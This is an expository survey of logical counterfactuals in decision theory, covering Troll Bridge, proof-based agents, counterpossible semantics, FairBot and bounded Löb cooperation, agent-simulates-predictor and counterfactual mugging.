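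Demski also compares the problem with the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking seems to have no reason to abstain, yet the theory appears to advise against it because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion. Crossing is bad news because inconsistency would cause both the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge.

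The comparison works because both kinds of agent evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against many objections of this type, but he says those defences don't work against Troll Bridge. The link between crossing and explosion exists only because the agent accepts a proof of it, whereas the link between smoking and cancer is a medical fact that doesn't depend on how the smoker reasons about it.

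### Escapes and their price

All the versions depend on some form of the chicken rule. An agent with the rule can prove that a safe bridge will blow up, but removing the rule leaves the agent open to spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. He acknowledges that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

Eisenstat devised his example to test a proposed solution based on proof length. Garrabrant had informally conjectured that a conditional with a short proof describes a real consequence if the opposite conditional has no comparably short proof. Suppose the agent in the original example searches only for proofs up to length n. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 then grows only like log n. One can also prove in PA that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and finding that it doesn't take action 1, but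 any such proof is longer than n. The shorter proof therefore supports the wrong conditional. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed another way to use proof lengths, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

An agent might instead let its beliefs follow logic only approximately, so that a proof of B doesn't quite force it to stay. This can block step 2 of the probabilistic argument. But anyone could then make a guaranteed profit by betting against the agent, and fixing that fault would make it refuse to cross again. Demski calls the approach unprincipled, because every consideration except this problem favours making the agent's beliefs follow logic more closely.

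Another suggestion is to let the agent stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterward. Demski answers that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are still poor. If it mistook a useful line of thought for a harmful one, it would also have no way to discover the error.

The agent could also keep its estimates of what each action would cause separate from its conditional probabilities. Suppose again that PA proves B. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is then −10, but its separate estimate may still be +10, so it crosses for the payoff and the bridge holds. The argument for □B → B therefore fails, and the agent never encounters a proof of B. However, the agent may be open to a Dutch book. Demski argues that a bettor can exploit any agent whose two kinds of estimate differ.

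He hopes to avoid this by having the two estimates agree in every actual situation and differ only in hypothetical ones, such as the supposition that PA proves B. In Troll Bridge, both would then be +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two estimates differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from evidential decision theory, so obviously nobody should cross and the dilemma would disappear. He had not yet constructed a theory that makes the two estimates agree in this way.

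## Counterfactuals about one's own output

To compare two actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each of them. But if A returns 10, supposing that it returns 5 contradicts PA, so any claim about the payoff follows. The agent therefore needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be the case if a fixed computation had a different output.

Mathematicians seem to make such claims without difficulty. A mathematician who is asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might answer that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ would have a solution in positive whole numbers for some n above 2, and that Andrew Wiles's proof would contain a mistake. "2 + 2 would be 5" seems like a bad answer. Yet the theorem could not have been false, just as A could not have returned 5.

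### Are all such conditionals true?

Philosophers call a conditional of the form "if P were so, Q would be so" a counterpossible when P is impossible. On the standard view, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every counterpossible is true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this view and derives it from the idea that counterfactuals are about possible worlds:

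1. Whether "if P were so, Q would be so" is true depends only on which possible worlds make P true, and which of those also make Q true.
2. If P is impossible, no possible world makes it true. Both sets of worlds are then empty, whatever Q is. So all conditionals that begin "if P were so" have the same truth value.
3. "If P were so, P would be so" is true. So all the others are true as well.

Williamson accepts "if Fermat's last theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5". Critics object that Wiles could then have replaced his long proof with this one line, since 2 + 2 is not 5. Williamson answers that even a true claim has to be established before anyone can use it in a proof, and nobody had a way to establish this conditional that would have shortened the work. He compares the conditional to "every unicorn is a fish", which sounds wrong but counts as true in standard logic because there are no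 unicorns to serve as counterexamples.

A well-known case against the standard view, based on work by Daniel Nolan in 1997, concerns whether sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible. On the standard view, "they would have cared" and "they would not have cared" are both true, but most people accept only the second. Williamson attributes this reaction to a fallible rule of thumb for judging conditionals.

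Even if Williamson is right about English, an agent cannot choose between actions using conditionals that are all true. His distinction between truth and knowledge explains how such conditionals could still guide an agent for a while. Before A knows which action it will take, it may be able to prove that taking the five yields $5 but not that it yields $1 million. The proof-based agents relied on this difference between what they could and couldn't prove, which spurious proofs eliminated.

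### Impossible worlds

Nolan and others add impossible worlds to the possible ones. They can then count "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in South America would not have cared" as true, because the children presumably don't care in the closest impossible worlds where he squares it. Nolan proposed that every possible world is closer to the real one than any impossible world, so that ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic.

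It is hard to say which impossible worlds are close. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno treat an impossible world as a set of sentences, and count how many of them conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson doubts that counting gives a useful measure when the sets are infinite. He also objects that the truth of a counterfactual shouldn't normally depend on which name it uses for a thing. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, but a set of sentences can include "Hesperus is bright" and leave out "Phosphorus is bright". Similarly, a set of sentences about a program can include "A() = 5" along with "the last step of A's run produces 10, and A returns whatever that step produces". A theory for agents has to specify which facts about the run change along with the output.

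Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, distinguish degrees of impossibility. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, so it is impossible for gold to have atomic number 50. If that supposition led to a world without logic, one could no longer infer that gold would still be a metal. Huang and Wen therefore use three layers:

- worlds that are possible in the ordinary sense
- worlds that break laws about the nature of things, such as the atomic number of gold, but obey classical logic
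- "anti-logical" worlds, in which any collection of sentences may be true

Their rules evaluate a logically possible supposition only in worlds that obey logic. In the stronger of their two systems, every supposition also selects at least one world, so no conditional is true merely because no world is selected.

Huang and Wen do not discuss agents or programs, but their logic treats a basic sentence as having no inner structure, so a world that conforms to it could make "A() = 5" true. A selection function picks the worlds for each supposition, and the logic constrains this function too loosely to determine whether taking the five yields $5 or a million dollars in those worlds. Impossible worlds therefore allow some counterpossibles to be false, but they don't determine which ones.

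### What an agent needs

In the discussion below *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that everyday counterfactuals are conditional probabilities from a different state of belief. "If it had rained, we would not have come" describes what the speakers, before they set out, would have expected to do if it rained. On this reading, the answer about Fermat describes what a mathematician who hasn't seen a proof would expect, and a theory of logical uncertainty could supply the probabilities.

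Demski doubts that this directly helps an agent, which uses its counterfactuals to act. The failures of earlier agents suggest what a successful account would have to deliver:

- The payoff the agent foresees for the action it takes is the payoff it gets.
- Its estimates for other actions stay sensible even when it can prove that it won't take them.
- It accepts every proof it finds and still crosses the troll's bridge.
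- It can correct bad estimates from experience, although experience shows only the payoffs of actions it takes.

### Ranking consequences by proof length

Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length suggests a simple rule, which is to assign each action the payoff with the shortest proof. In the choice between the two bills, the proof of "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" needs only a few lines of U's code. A proof of "if A() = 5, then U() = 0" has to show that A() ≠ 5, which normally means tracing A's run. If A takes a million steps to decide, this proof is likely to be about a million steps long. The rule therefore correctly assigns a payoff of $5 to taking the $5 bill, even though both conditionals are true.

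The rule fails when PA can prove something about A's choice without tracing A's run. In Eisenstat's counterexample, doubling the agent's limit on proof length adds only a fixed amount to the length of the misleading proof but doubles the minimum length of the correct one. A longer search therefore makes the ranking favor the wrong answer more strongly. The ranking also depends on the formal system, because different axioms or abbreviations can shorten one proof and not another.

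### Changing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tell an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The function answers the question of which of its own outputs would have the best result. To compare the outputs, the agent uses a diagram of what depends on what, with a node for the output of the function. It sets this node to each possible value in turn, cuts the links that lead into it, and works out the effects on everything downstream. In symbols, it picks the action a with the highest value of

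E(payoff | do(output = a)),

where "do" marks an intervention as opposed to an observation.

In the five-and-ten problem, setting the agent's output node to 5 gives a payoff of $5 and setting it to 10 gives $10, so the agent takes the $10. A proof that the output will be 10 doesn't change these payoffs, because the proof concerns what determines the node, and the intervention cuts those links. In the Troll Bridge problem, supposing that the agent crosses needn't make PA inconsistent, as long as the diagram places PA's consistency upstream of the decision. If another program computes the same function, a single intervention changes both programs' outputs.

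*Functional Decision Theory* claims that agents who follow its theory get higher payoffs than those who follow causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, and higher payoffs than those who follow evidential decision theory in the Smoking Lesion. *On Functional Decision Theory* disputes judging decision theories by such payoffs, using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. The paper still holds that taking both is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. The agent can already see what the boxes contain, so to consider an intervention that also changes the earlier prediction, it must imagine contents different from the ones it sees.

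A more basic problem is that someone has to draw the diagram. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* illustrates this with a person who guesses heads when a coin lands tails. If the person had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. But one can also describe the case by the guess and whether it matches the coin. If the mismatch stays fixed, a guess of tails would have made the coin land heads. Knowledge of physical causes rules this out for a coin.

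Suppose an agent guesses the parity of a remote digit of pi. A logical inductor gives joint probabilities for the guess and the parity, but these fit a diagram that holds the parity fixed and one that holds the mismatch fixed equally well. An agent using the second diagram would conclude that its guess controls a digit of pi. The intervention gives sensible answers with the right diagram, but the probabilities alone do not determine which diagram is right. The strongest objection to the method is therefore that the diagram has to contain the counterfactual knowledge the agent was looking for.

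### Subjective counterfactuals

Demski proposes giving up the search for one correct procedure for evaluating counterfactuals. The laws of probability rule out certain combinations of beliefs, but they do not determine what anyone should believe about the weather. He wants similar laws for counterfactuals, with the rest left to the agent's opinions and experience.

C(Q | a) is the claim that Q would hold if the agent took action a. Demski's basic law is that if C(Q | a) is true and the agent does take a, then Q is true. Taking the ten-dollar bill therefore refutes the claim that it would yield nothing. The agent has no chicken rule and explores only when it values the information enough. Once it learns that the ten yields $10, it takes the ten. It can still estimate that the five-dollar bill would yield $5 after proving that it won't take that bill, because a proof of "if a, then Q" doesn't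 have to imply C(Q | a).

This law alone is too weak, as Demski shows with a repeated Newcomb's problem. The small box contains $1, and the big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Let p be the agent's own probability that it will do so. Two hypotheses give different estimates:

| Hypothesis | Take only the big box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| The contents don't depend on the choice | 10p | 1 + 10p |
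| The contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

If p is one half, the first hypothesis predicts $5 for taking only the big box and $6 for taking both, and the second predicts $10 and $1. The second is right about every action the agent takes, but it may still lose. Suppose that traders who believe the first hypothesis dominate the market, and that the agent takes only the big box and receives $10. Those traders claim that taking both would have paid $11. Nobody can check this, so the price stays near $11, and traders who bet on $1 probably lose their money. The agent may therefore keep believing that taking both is better, and earn $1 a round instead of $10. Demski lists this result as something still to verify.

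Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief, arguing that an agent could reasonably think the predictor rewards it for taking one box only when it does so as an experiment. In that case, taking one box outside an experiment would earn nothing, and no experiment could show otherwise. Demski reports that Eisenstat later accepted Demski's argument that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree.

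An ordinary conditional bet would avoid the problem, because it is void if the agent takes the other action. The traders who predict $10 and $1 would lose nothing on the untested half of their prediction. But ordinary conditional prices must be consistent with proofs of the form "if a, then Q", so an agent that relies on these prices refuses to cross the troll's bridge. Demski therefore wants stronger laws under which counterfactual estimates come to match conditional ones with experience.

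Demski suggests, among other things, a new kind of contract that pays if Q and a both hold and returns the stake if a does not. Unlike the price of a bet that traders build from ordinary shares, its price would not have to jump when someone proves "if a, then Q". Adopting such contracts would mean rejecting the usual ratio formula for conditional probability even when Pr(a) is above 0, and Demski knows of no philosopher who does that. He expects that the agent would still need the chicken rule. He had not constructed the contracts or found the stronger laws, so his proposal sets out requirements for a solution but cannot yet be used to evaluate particular counterfactuals.

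### Supposing different source code

Jessica Taylor (2020), in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, argues that there may be no good account of logical counterfactuals, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that A outputs X. It still feels that it could have taken action Y, but then A would have to output Y, when it in fact outputs X.

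Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot is uncertain and can use ordinary conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get 5". Once it knows its action, those conditionals are vacuous. Taylor contrasts the kind of conditional the robot may use, such as "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", with counterfactuals such as "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals notes that only the first kind sounds wrong after a speaker has denied its "if" clause.

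When choosing between the two bills, a nonrealist agent compares the payoffs while it is undecided and takes the ten. But an observer who has already traced the agent's program can't use the same conditionals to judge whether the choice was good. Taylor considers this a serious drawback. She also accepts that the agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs, probably needs the chicken rule, and so has trouble with Troll Bridge.

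Her second alternative, which she prefers, is to suppose that the robot had different source code. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations, and a given program has only one policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and so a different program, B, and it would have seen B when it inspected its code. This involves no contradiction, because B does output Y. A proof that A returns 10 no longer prevents the robot from considering the five, since a robot that took the five would not be running A.

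Supposing that the robot runs B does change the past, because its programmers must then have written B, and something must have led them to do so. One commenter on Taylor's post suggested keeping the change small by using a copy of A with a single exception for the present situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her idea, but warns that a troll could punish such artificial exceptions.

Demski's main objection is that an agent with different code might be in a very different world. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for $10 and going right for $5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine programs that would go right despite the same experience. One such program might go right whenever it has had at least ten turns and has gone right on at most a tenth of them. Programs like this may come from unusual worlds, some of which offer much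 larger rewards for going right.

If one of those worlds looks attractive enough, the agent goes right each time its share of right turns falls to a tenth. It would then earn an average of $9.50 and never learn to go left every time. Demski admits that this argument is loose, since Taylor had not specified how the agent picks the alternative program. Taylor replies that the logical counterfactual is stranger still. Under it, the agent must imagine that a perfect maximiser of its goals would go right, when the natural explanation for going right is that the agent has other goals or isn't a maximiser. She grants that her approach resembles evidential decision theory, because it treats an action as a sign of what kind of agent one is.

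Taylor's case against incoherent worlds is convincing, but it doesn't rule out Demski's approach, in which C(Q | a) is an estimate that doesn't have to describe a complete world.

### Guarantees for agents that learn

Kosoy questions the standard that Demski uses to choose between theories. In the discussion below his essay, she asks why an agent should care that imaginary traders could exploit its beliefs if its environment never offers those trades. She thinks standards for good belief should come from standards for successful action. She works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis need not describe the whole world. The theory is designed to ensure that an agent will not do much worse than its most useful hypothesis guarantees.

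Kosoy notes that in a simple case, with a finite number of hypotheses and a series of episodes that each start afresh, an agent can treat the hypotheses like the arms of a slot machine, trying them and increasingly following those that bring high rewards. An agent that repeatedly chooses between the two bills would learn to take the ten in this way. The result doesn't depend on defining what the agent would have received from the five in a round where it took the ten, but it assumes that no mistake is irreversible. Kosoy adds that, even for ordinary Bayesian agents, practical algorithms with such guarantees exist only for narrow sets of hypotheses, such as environments with few states.

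These guarantees probably don't make counterfactuals entirely unnecessary, and she does not claim that they do. A regret guarantee depends on the reward another policy would have received. Each hypothesis has to include a prediction of that reward, and the agent can test the prediction only for policies it tries.

Demski concedes that relying on imaginary traders is a weakness, but defends the method because it keeps leading to properties attractive for other reasons. Kosoy also asked for a specific problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it doesn't respect logic. Demski had none, and he finds it plausible that such learners would handle problems like Troll Bridge by discarding the hypotheses that do badly. He still worries that this success wouldn't reveal what the correct reasoning is. He expects a highly capable learner to use logic internally, even if its learning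 rule doesn't refer to logic, and one could then ask how its internal reasoning avoids the proof that the bridge will blow up.

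## Predictors and other programs that reason about the agent

The troll in Troll Bridge punishes an agent for how it reasons, but other programs can reward an agent for reasoning about them. In those cases, the self-fulfilling proofs that Löb's theorem supplies become useful.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that read each other's source code before they move. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Agents that use a reflective oracle defect in this game, even against an exact copy.

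CliqueBot does better by cooperating if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but adding a comment to one of two CliqueBots makes both defect. A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that run each other never finish. Levine explains that they can avoid this by sometimes acting without running anything. Suppose each program cooperates immediately 5% of the time and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its action. Two such programs start a chain of simulations that is 20 programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes programs of this type among several that cooperate with each other in a Nash equilibrium.

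### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It is less obvious what two FairBots do against each other, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

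Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Together, these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

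Slepnev had already proved this result in an unpublished draft. Löb's theorem here guarantees a proof that raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it guaranteed one that cost the agent five dollars. The effects differ because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects only by default, which makes the sentence about cooperation the self-fulfilling one.

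The two programs can cooperate without sharing code or even axioms. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA plus "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one using PA plus "PA is consistent". These theories contradict each other, but the argument for cooperation requires only that both contain PA.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA plus "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second condition needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector when its search for a proof fails, and PA cannot prove that any such search fails without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates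 with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot may have to search forever, so no computer can run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies FairBotₖ, which searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds nothing. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate if k is large enough and defect if k is too small for any proof. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens for huge k, none of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason. Many expected each program to wait for a proof about the other until it reached its limit, and then defect.

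The argument applies the bounded form of Löb's theorem to the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". Proof length is now limited, so the characters in each step of the ordinary proof count. Combining two proofs gives a proof about as long as both together. Proving in PA that a particular proof exists usually takes more characters than the proof itself.

These costs stay below k because a single PA proof of fixed length establishes the result for all large k. Applying the result to one value of k mainly requires writing that number down, and 10^100 takes only 333 binary digits. The resulting proof is far shorter than k, and neither program has to trace the other's search. Programs with different code and different limits also cooperate once both limits are large enough, if each searches somewhat longer when its opponent's code is longer.

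Critch uses the result to challenge causal decision theory. Suppose the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. No program can print "defect" and collect 3 against FairBotₖ, though it may seem that one of the two should have done so, since neither output physically affects the other. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector. Functional decision theory's diagrams are meant to represent this kind of dependence.

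The published proof of the bounded theorem turned out to have a gap. An AI model found it in 2026 while checking a list of open problems for Levine, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July. Levine's survey of September 2026 lists what remained to be established:

- How long can the shortest proof of φ be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols? Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants.
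- For a specific proof system, can one establish "internal domination"? The system itself would have to prove that certain length limits in the argument eventually exceed others. The repaired argument could then give an explicit value of k above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate.
- For two actual programs and a weak proof system, what is the smallest k at which cooperation appears, and does it grow only polynomially with the length of the programs?

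*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves the bounded theorem for one concrete system, with a computer-checked proof in the formal language Lean. Mutual cooperation in that system no longer depends on unproved assumptions about the resources needed to check proofs. However, the proof shows that a threshold for k exists without giving its value, so it is still unclear whether two programs with a practical limit would cooperate.

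### DupocBot against CupodBot

In the Lean formalisation, FairBotₖ is named DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot is the same program with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent defects. When k is large enough, two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two DupocBots cooperate.

Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked in 2022 what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that, for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs above, they get 3 and 0. The proof uses a symmetry:

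1. The proof system has a name for each action. Its only axiom about the names is that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, in either order. Exchanging the names throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Exchanging the actions in both programs turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. A search in the exchanged match succeeds exactly when the corresponding search in the original match does. So the two programs must make opposite moves.
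3. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because the proof system is sound. So DupocBot is the one that defects.

CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither fact has a proof of length k or less, so both programs' searches fail. Raising k doesn't help, because the programs then search further, which also lengthens any proof that traces their searches. The result is for this particular proof system, and one that treated the two actions differently might give another outcome.

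The formalisation also corrects an example from the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell. Their program DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and they expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. But DIMCID has the same flaw as the agent that took five dollars instead of ten. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false, which makes the conditional provable, so DIMCID defects. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent once k is large enough.

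Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, nine remain undecided. In one of them, DupocBot faces a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and defects if it finds one. Against DupocBot that search fails, so the program cooperates. But for DupocBot to cooperate, it must find a proof that the program's search fails, and this proof has to fit within the same limit k. Whether DupocBot can find one depends on an open question about the length of the shortest proof that the system has no contradiction of a given length. PrudentBot avoided a similar obstacle, in a setting with no limit on proof length, by using a stronger theory, but a stronger theory doesn't shorten the search.

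### When deducing the prediction costs a million dollars

Being able to prove more helps FairBot, but it hurts an agent in "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that Slepnev posted in 2011. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone. The second box always contains $1,000.

| | Agent takes the first box | Agent takes both |
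|---|---|---|
| First box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| First box empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The formal version in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* uses the best-first agent that took the ten-dollar bill as the player. The agent can search PA proofs of any length, and it starts with the highest payoff, $1,001,000. The predictor has much less computing power, since it searches only proofs up to some large length N, but it uses the axioms of standard set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The predictor leaves the first box empty unless it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box.

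1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove whether the first box is full.
2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof at its first test and takes both.
3. Suppose the box is empty. PA then proves that taking both yields $1,000, and it proves no higher payoff for either action. The agent again takes both.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are short enough for the predictor to prove them within its limit. So it proves that the agent takes both boxes and leaves the first one empty.

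The agent gets $1,000, while a program that always takes only the first box gets $1,000,000 because the predictor can easily prove that program's choice.

The outcome changes if the agent and the predictor swap methods. Suppose the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches only proofs up to length N in set theory. The agent can no longer trace the predictor's search, but it can prove in a few lines that PA is sound. It can also prove that PA can prove what the agent's own finite run outputs. So it proves that the predictor fills the first box if and only if the agent takes only that box, and hence that taking only the first box yields $1,000,000. If set theory is consistent, the agent finds no proof of the higher payoff of $1,001,000, so it takes only the first box and gets $1,000,000. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same two results when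 the agent and the predictor both use oracles instead of bounded searches.

In the losing case, the agent is arguably right to take both boxes, since its theory cannot prove the predictor's theory consistent and so gives it no reason to trust the prediction. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this point but still finds the agent's reasoning worrying, because the agent can prove that taking only the first box yields nothing but not that it yields a million dollars. If the agent could prove both, it would at least be clear that it had proved something spurious.

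The objection to the agent seems stronger when one compares whole policies. The agent can deduce the prediction without losing anything, but it loses money if it lets the deduction affect its choice, since the predictor can foresee that it will. If the agent commits while it still has 99% confidence in the predictor and doesn't know the prediction, a policy of taking only the first box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent can later deduce the contents and still follow its policy. It also has to choose the policy by reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow, or the predictor will have no proof and will leave the first box empty.

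### A mugging that depends on a digit of pi

Choosing a policy before learning a fact is harder to justify when the fact makes the policy bad for the agent. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and earns nothing.

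Writers on decision theory have discussed a version with a logical coin since at least 2009, when *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* appeared. The coin is the parity of a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been odd. As before, an agent that hasn't computed the digit values paying at $4,950. Once it has proved that the digit is odd, it can no longer imagine an ordinary possible world in which the digit is even. As *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* puts it, the algorithm then seems to be "asked to pay up because 2+2=4".

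There is still a case for paying. Suppose that Omega explains the arrangement before the agent can compute the digit and lets the agent rewrite its own code. Rewriting itself to pay is worth $4,950, so an agent that would otherwise refuse later has a reason to change itself now. Many decision theorists would prefer a theory under which the agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, without having to make the commitment first.

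Refusal also looks worse in a symmetric variant that Chris Leong and Slepnev suggested independently. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, calls it the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the opposite result. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 either way, and one that always refuses gets nothing. Paying leaves the agent better off in the actual world, which isn't true in the original mugging, so someone who cares only about the actual world can accept the argument for paying in the symmetric variant and still refuse in the original.

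In the logical version, it is also unclear what Omega predicts. Suppose the digit is even. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that Omega can't ask what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was odd, since a correct check would have shown that it was even. If the agent doesn't check, Omega can simulate telling it that the digit is odd. *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* likewise holds that the problem is well defined only once someone specifies how Omega predicts.

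The specification can change the best policy. Suppose that Omega simulates the agent, tells it that the digit is odd, and lets it check:

| Policy | Digit odd | Digit even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Check, and pay only if the digit is even | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

In the last row, if the digit is even, the simulated agent discovers this and pays, so the real agent collects $10,000. If the digit is odd, the agent refuses and loses nothing. This agent acts on everything it has computed and still does better than one that always pays.

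Omega can prevent this by also altering the simulated agent's calculation, so that it finds the digit odd when it checks. The checking policy is then worth nothing, and always paying is best again. But an agent that finds the digit odd can no longer be sure that it calculated correctly, because it might be the simulated agent. It is then partly uncertain whether its own program is running normally. So the pure puzzle about logical facts arises only if the agent is certain that the digit is odd and still gives weight to the case where it is even.

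*The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* avoids this with an ordinary coin by describing two world programs. In one, the agent decides whether to pay $10. In the other, the predictor pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid in the first. If the problem stipulates that the agent cares equally about both worlds, paying has a total value of $90, and a proof-based agent can prove this. With a logical coin, only one of the worlds is consistent with arithmetic, so the equal weights need another justification, which might be what the agent believed before it calculated the digit.

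### How early to choose a policy

Updateless decision theory applies this idea to ordinary facts by judging policies according to the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 0 or 1 to every claim about a digit of pi, so to treat logical facts the same way, the agent needs the beliefs of a reasoner that has not yet worked them out. Benson-Tilsen's proof-based version of the theory does not include such beliefs.

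Demski's agent of 2017, which chooses its policy for day n by a logical inductor's prices on an earlier day f(n), does have them. If p is the price of "the digit is even" on day f(n), paying looks worthwhile when

p × $10,000 > (1 − p) × $100,

or in other words when p is above about 1%. So the early beliefs don't have to be exact, as long as the inductor hasn't yet become nearly certain that the digit is odd. The same agent can take one box in "agent simulates predictor" if day f(n) comes before it has deduced the prediction and after it has learned that the predictor is usually right.

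It is hard to say how early that day should be. If f(n) is close to n, the inductor's prices may already reveal the digit, in which case the agent refuses to pay. If f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, an agent choosing on day 1,000,000 relies on prices from about day 14, which may be useless. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the aim is to ignore enough logic that the agent pays Omega, but not so much that it fails to understand the problem and does "some random thing".

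There may be no day that meets both requirements. Suppose the inductor learns on day 50 that the digit is odd, but doesn't learn until day 80 that Omega rewards agents who would have paid. Before day 80, the agent sees no reason to pay, and by then it already knows the digit. It could try to remove only what it knows about the digit from its day-80 beliefs. But it would also have to remove whatever implies the parity, including the steps of the calculation, while keeping the rest of arithmetic. Deciding what to keep is again the problem of logical counterfactuals.

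Experience may not solve this either. Suppose the agent faces a new digit every day, usually refuses, and occasionally pays as an experiment that Omega can't foresee. Each experiment costs $100 on a day when the digit is odd and brings no reward on days when it is even, so the data favour refusing, much as random exploration misled Garrabrant's agent.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests a more limited goal. It distinguishes "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" updatelessness, in which an agent accepts a loss in some cases to gain in others. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma seems to be an all-upside case, while the original mugging is mixed. The post holds that an agent should have the all-upside kind, and that the mixed kind "falls apart" under logical uncertainty. The agent would then not have to honor every bargain that an earlier, more ignorant version of itself would have accepted.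 However, whether a policy has only an upside can itself be a logical fact that the agent has yet to work out, so the agent still needs some state of belief from which to judge.
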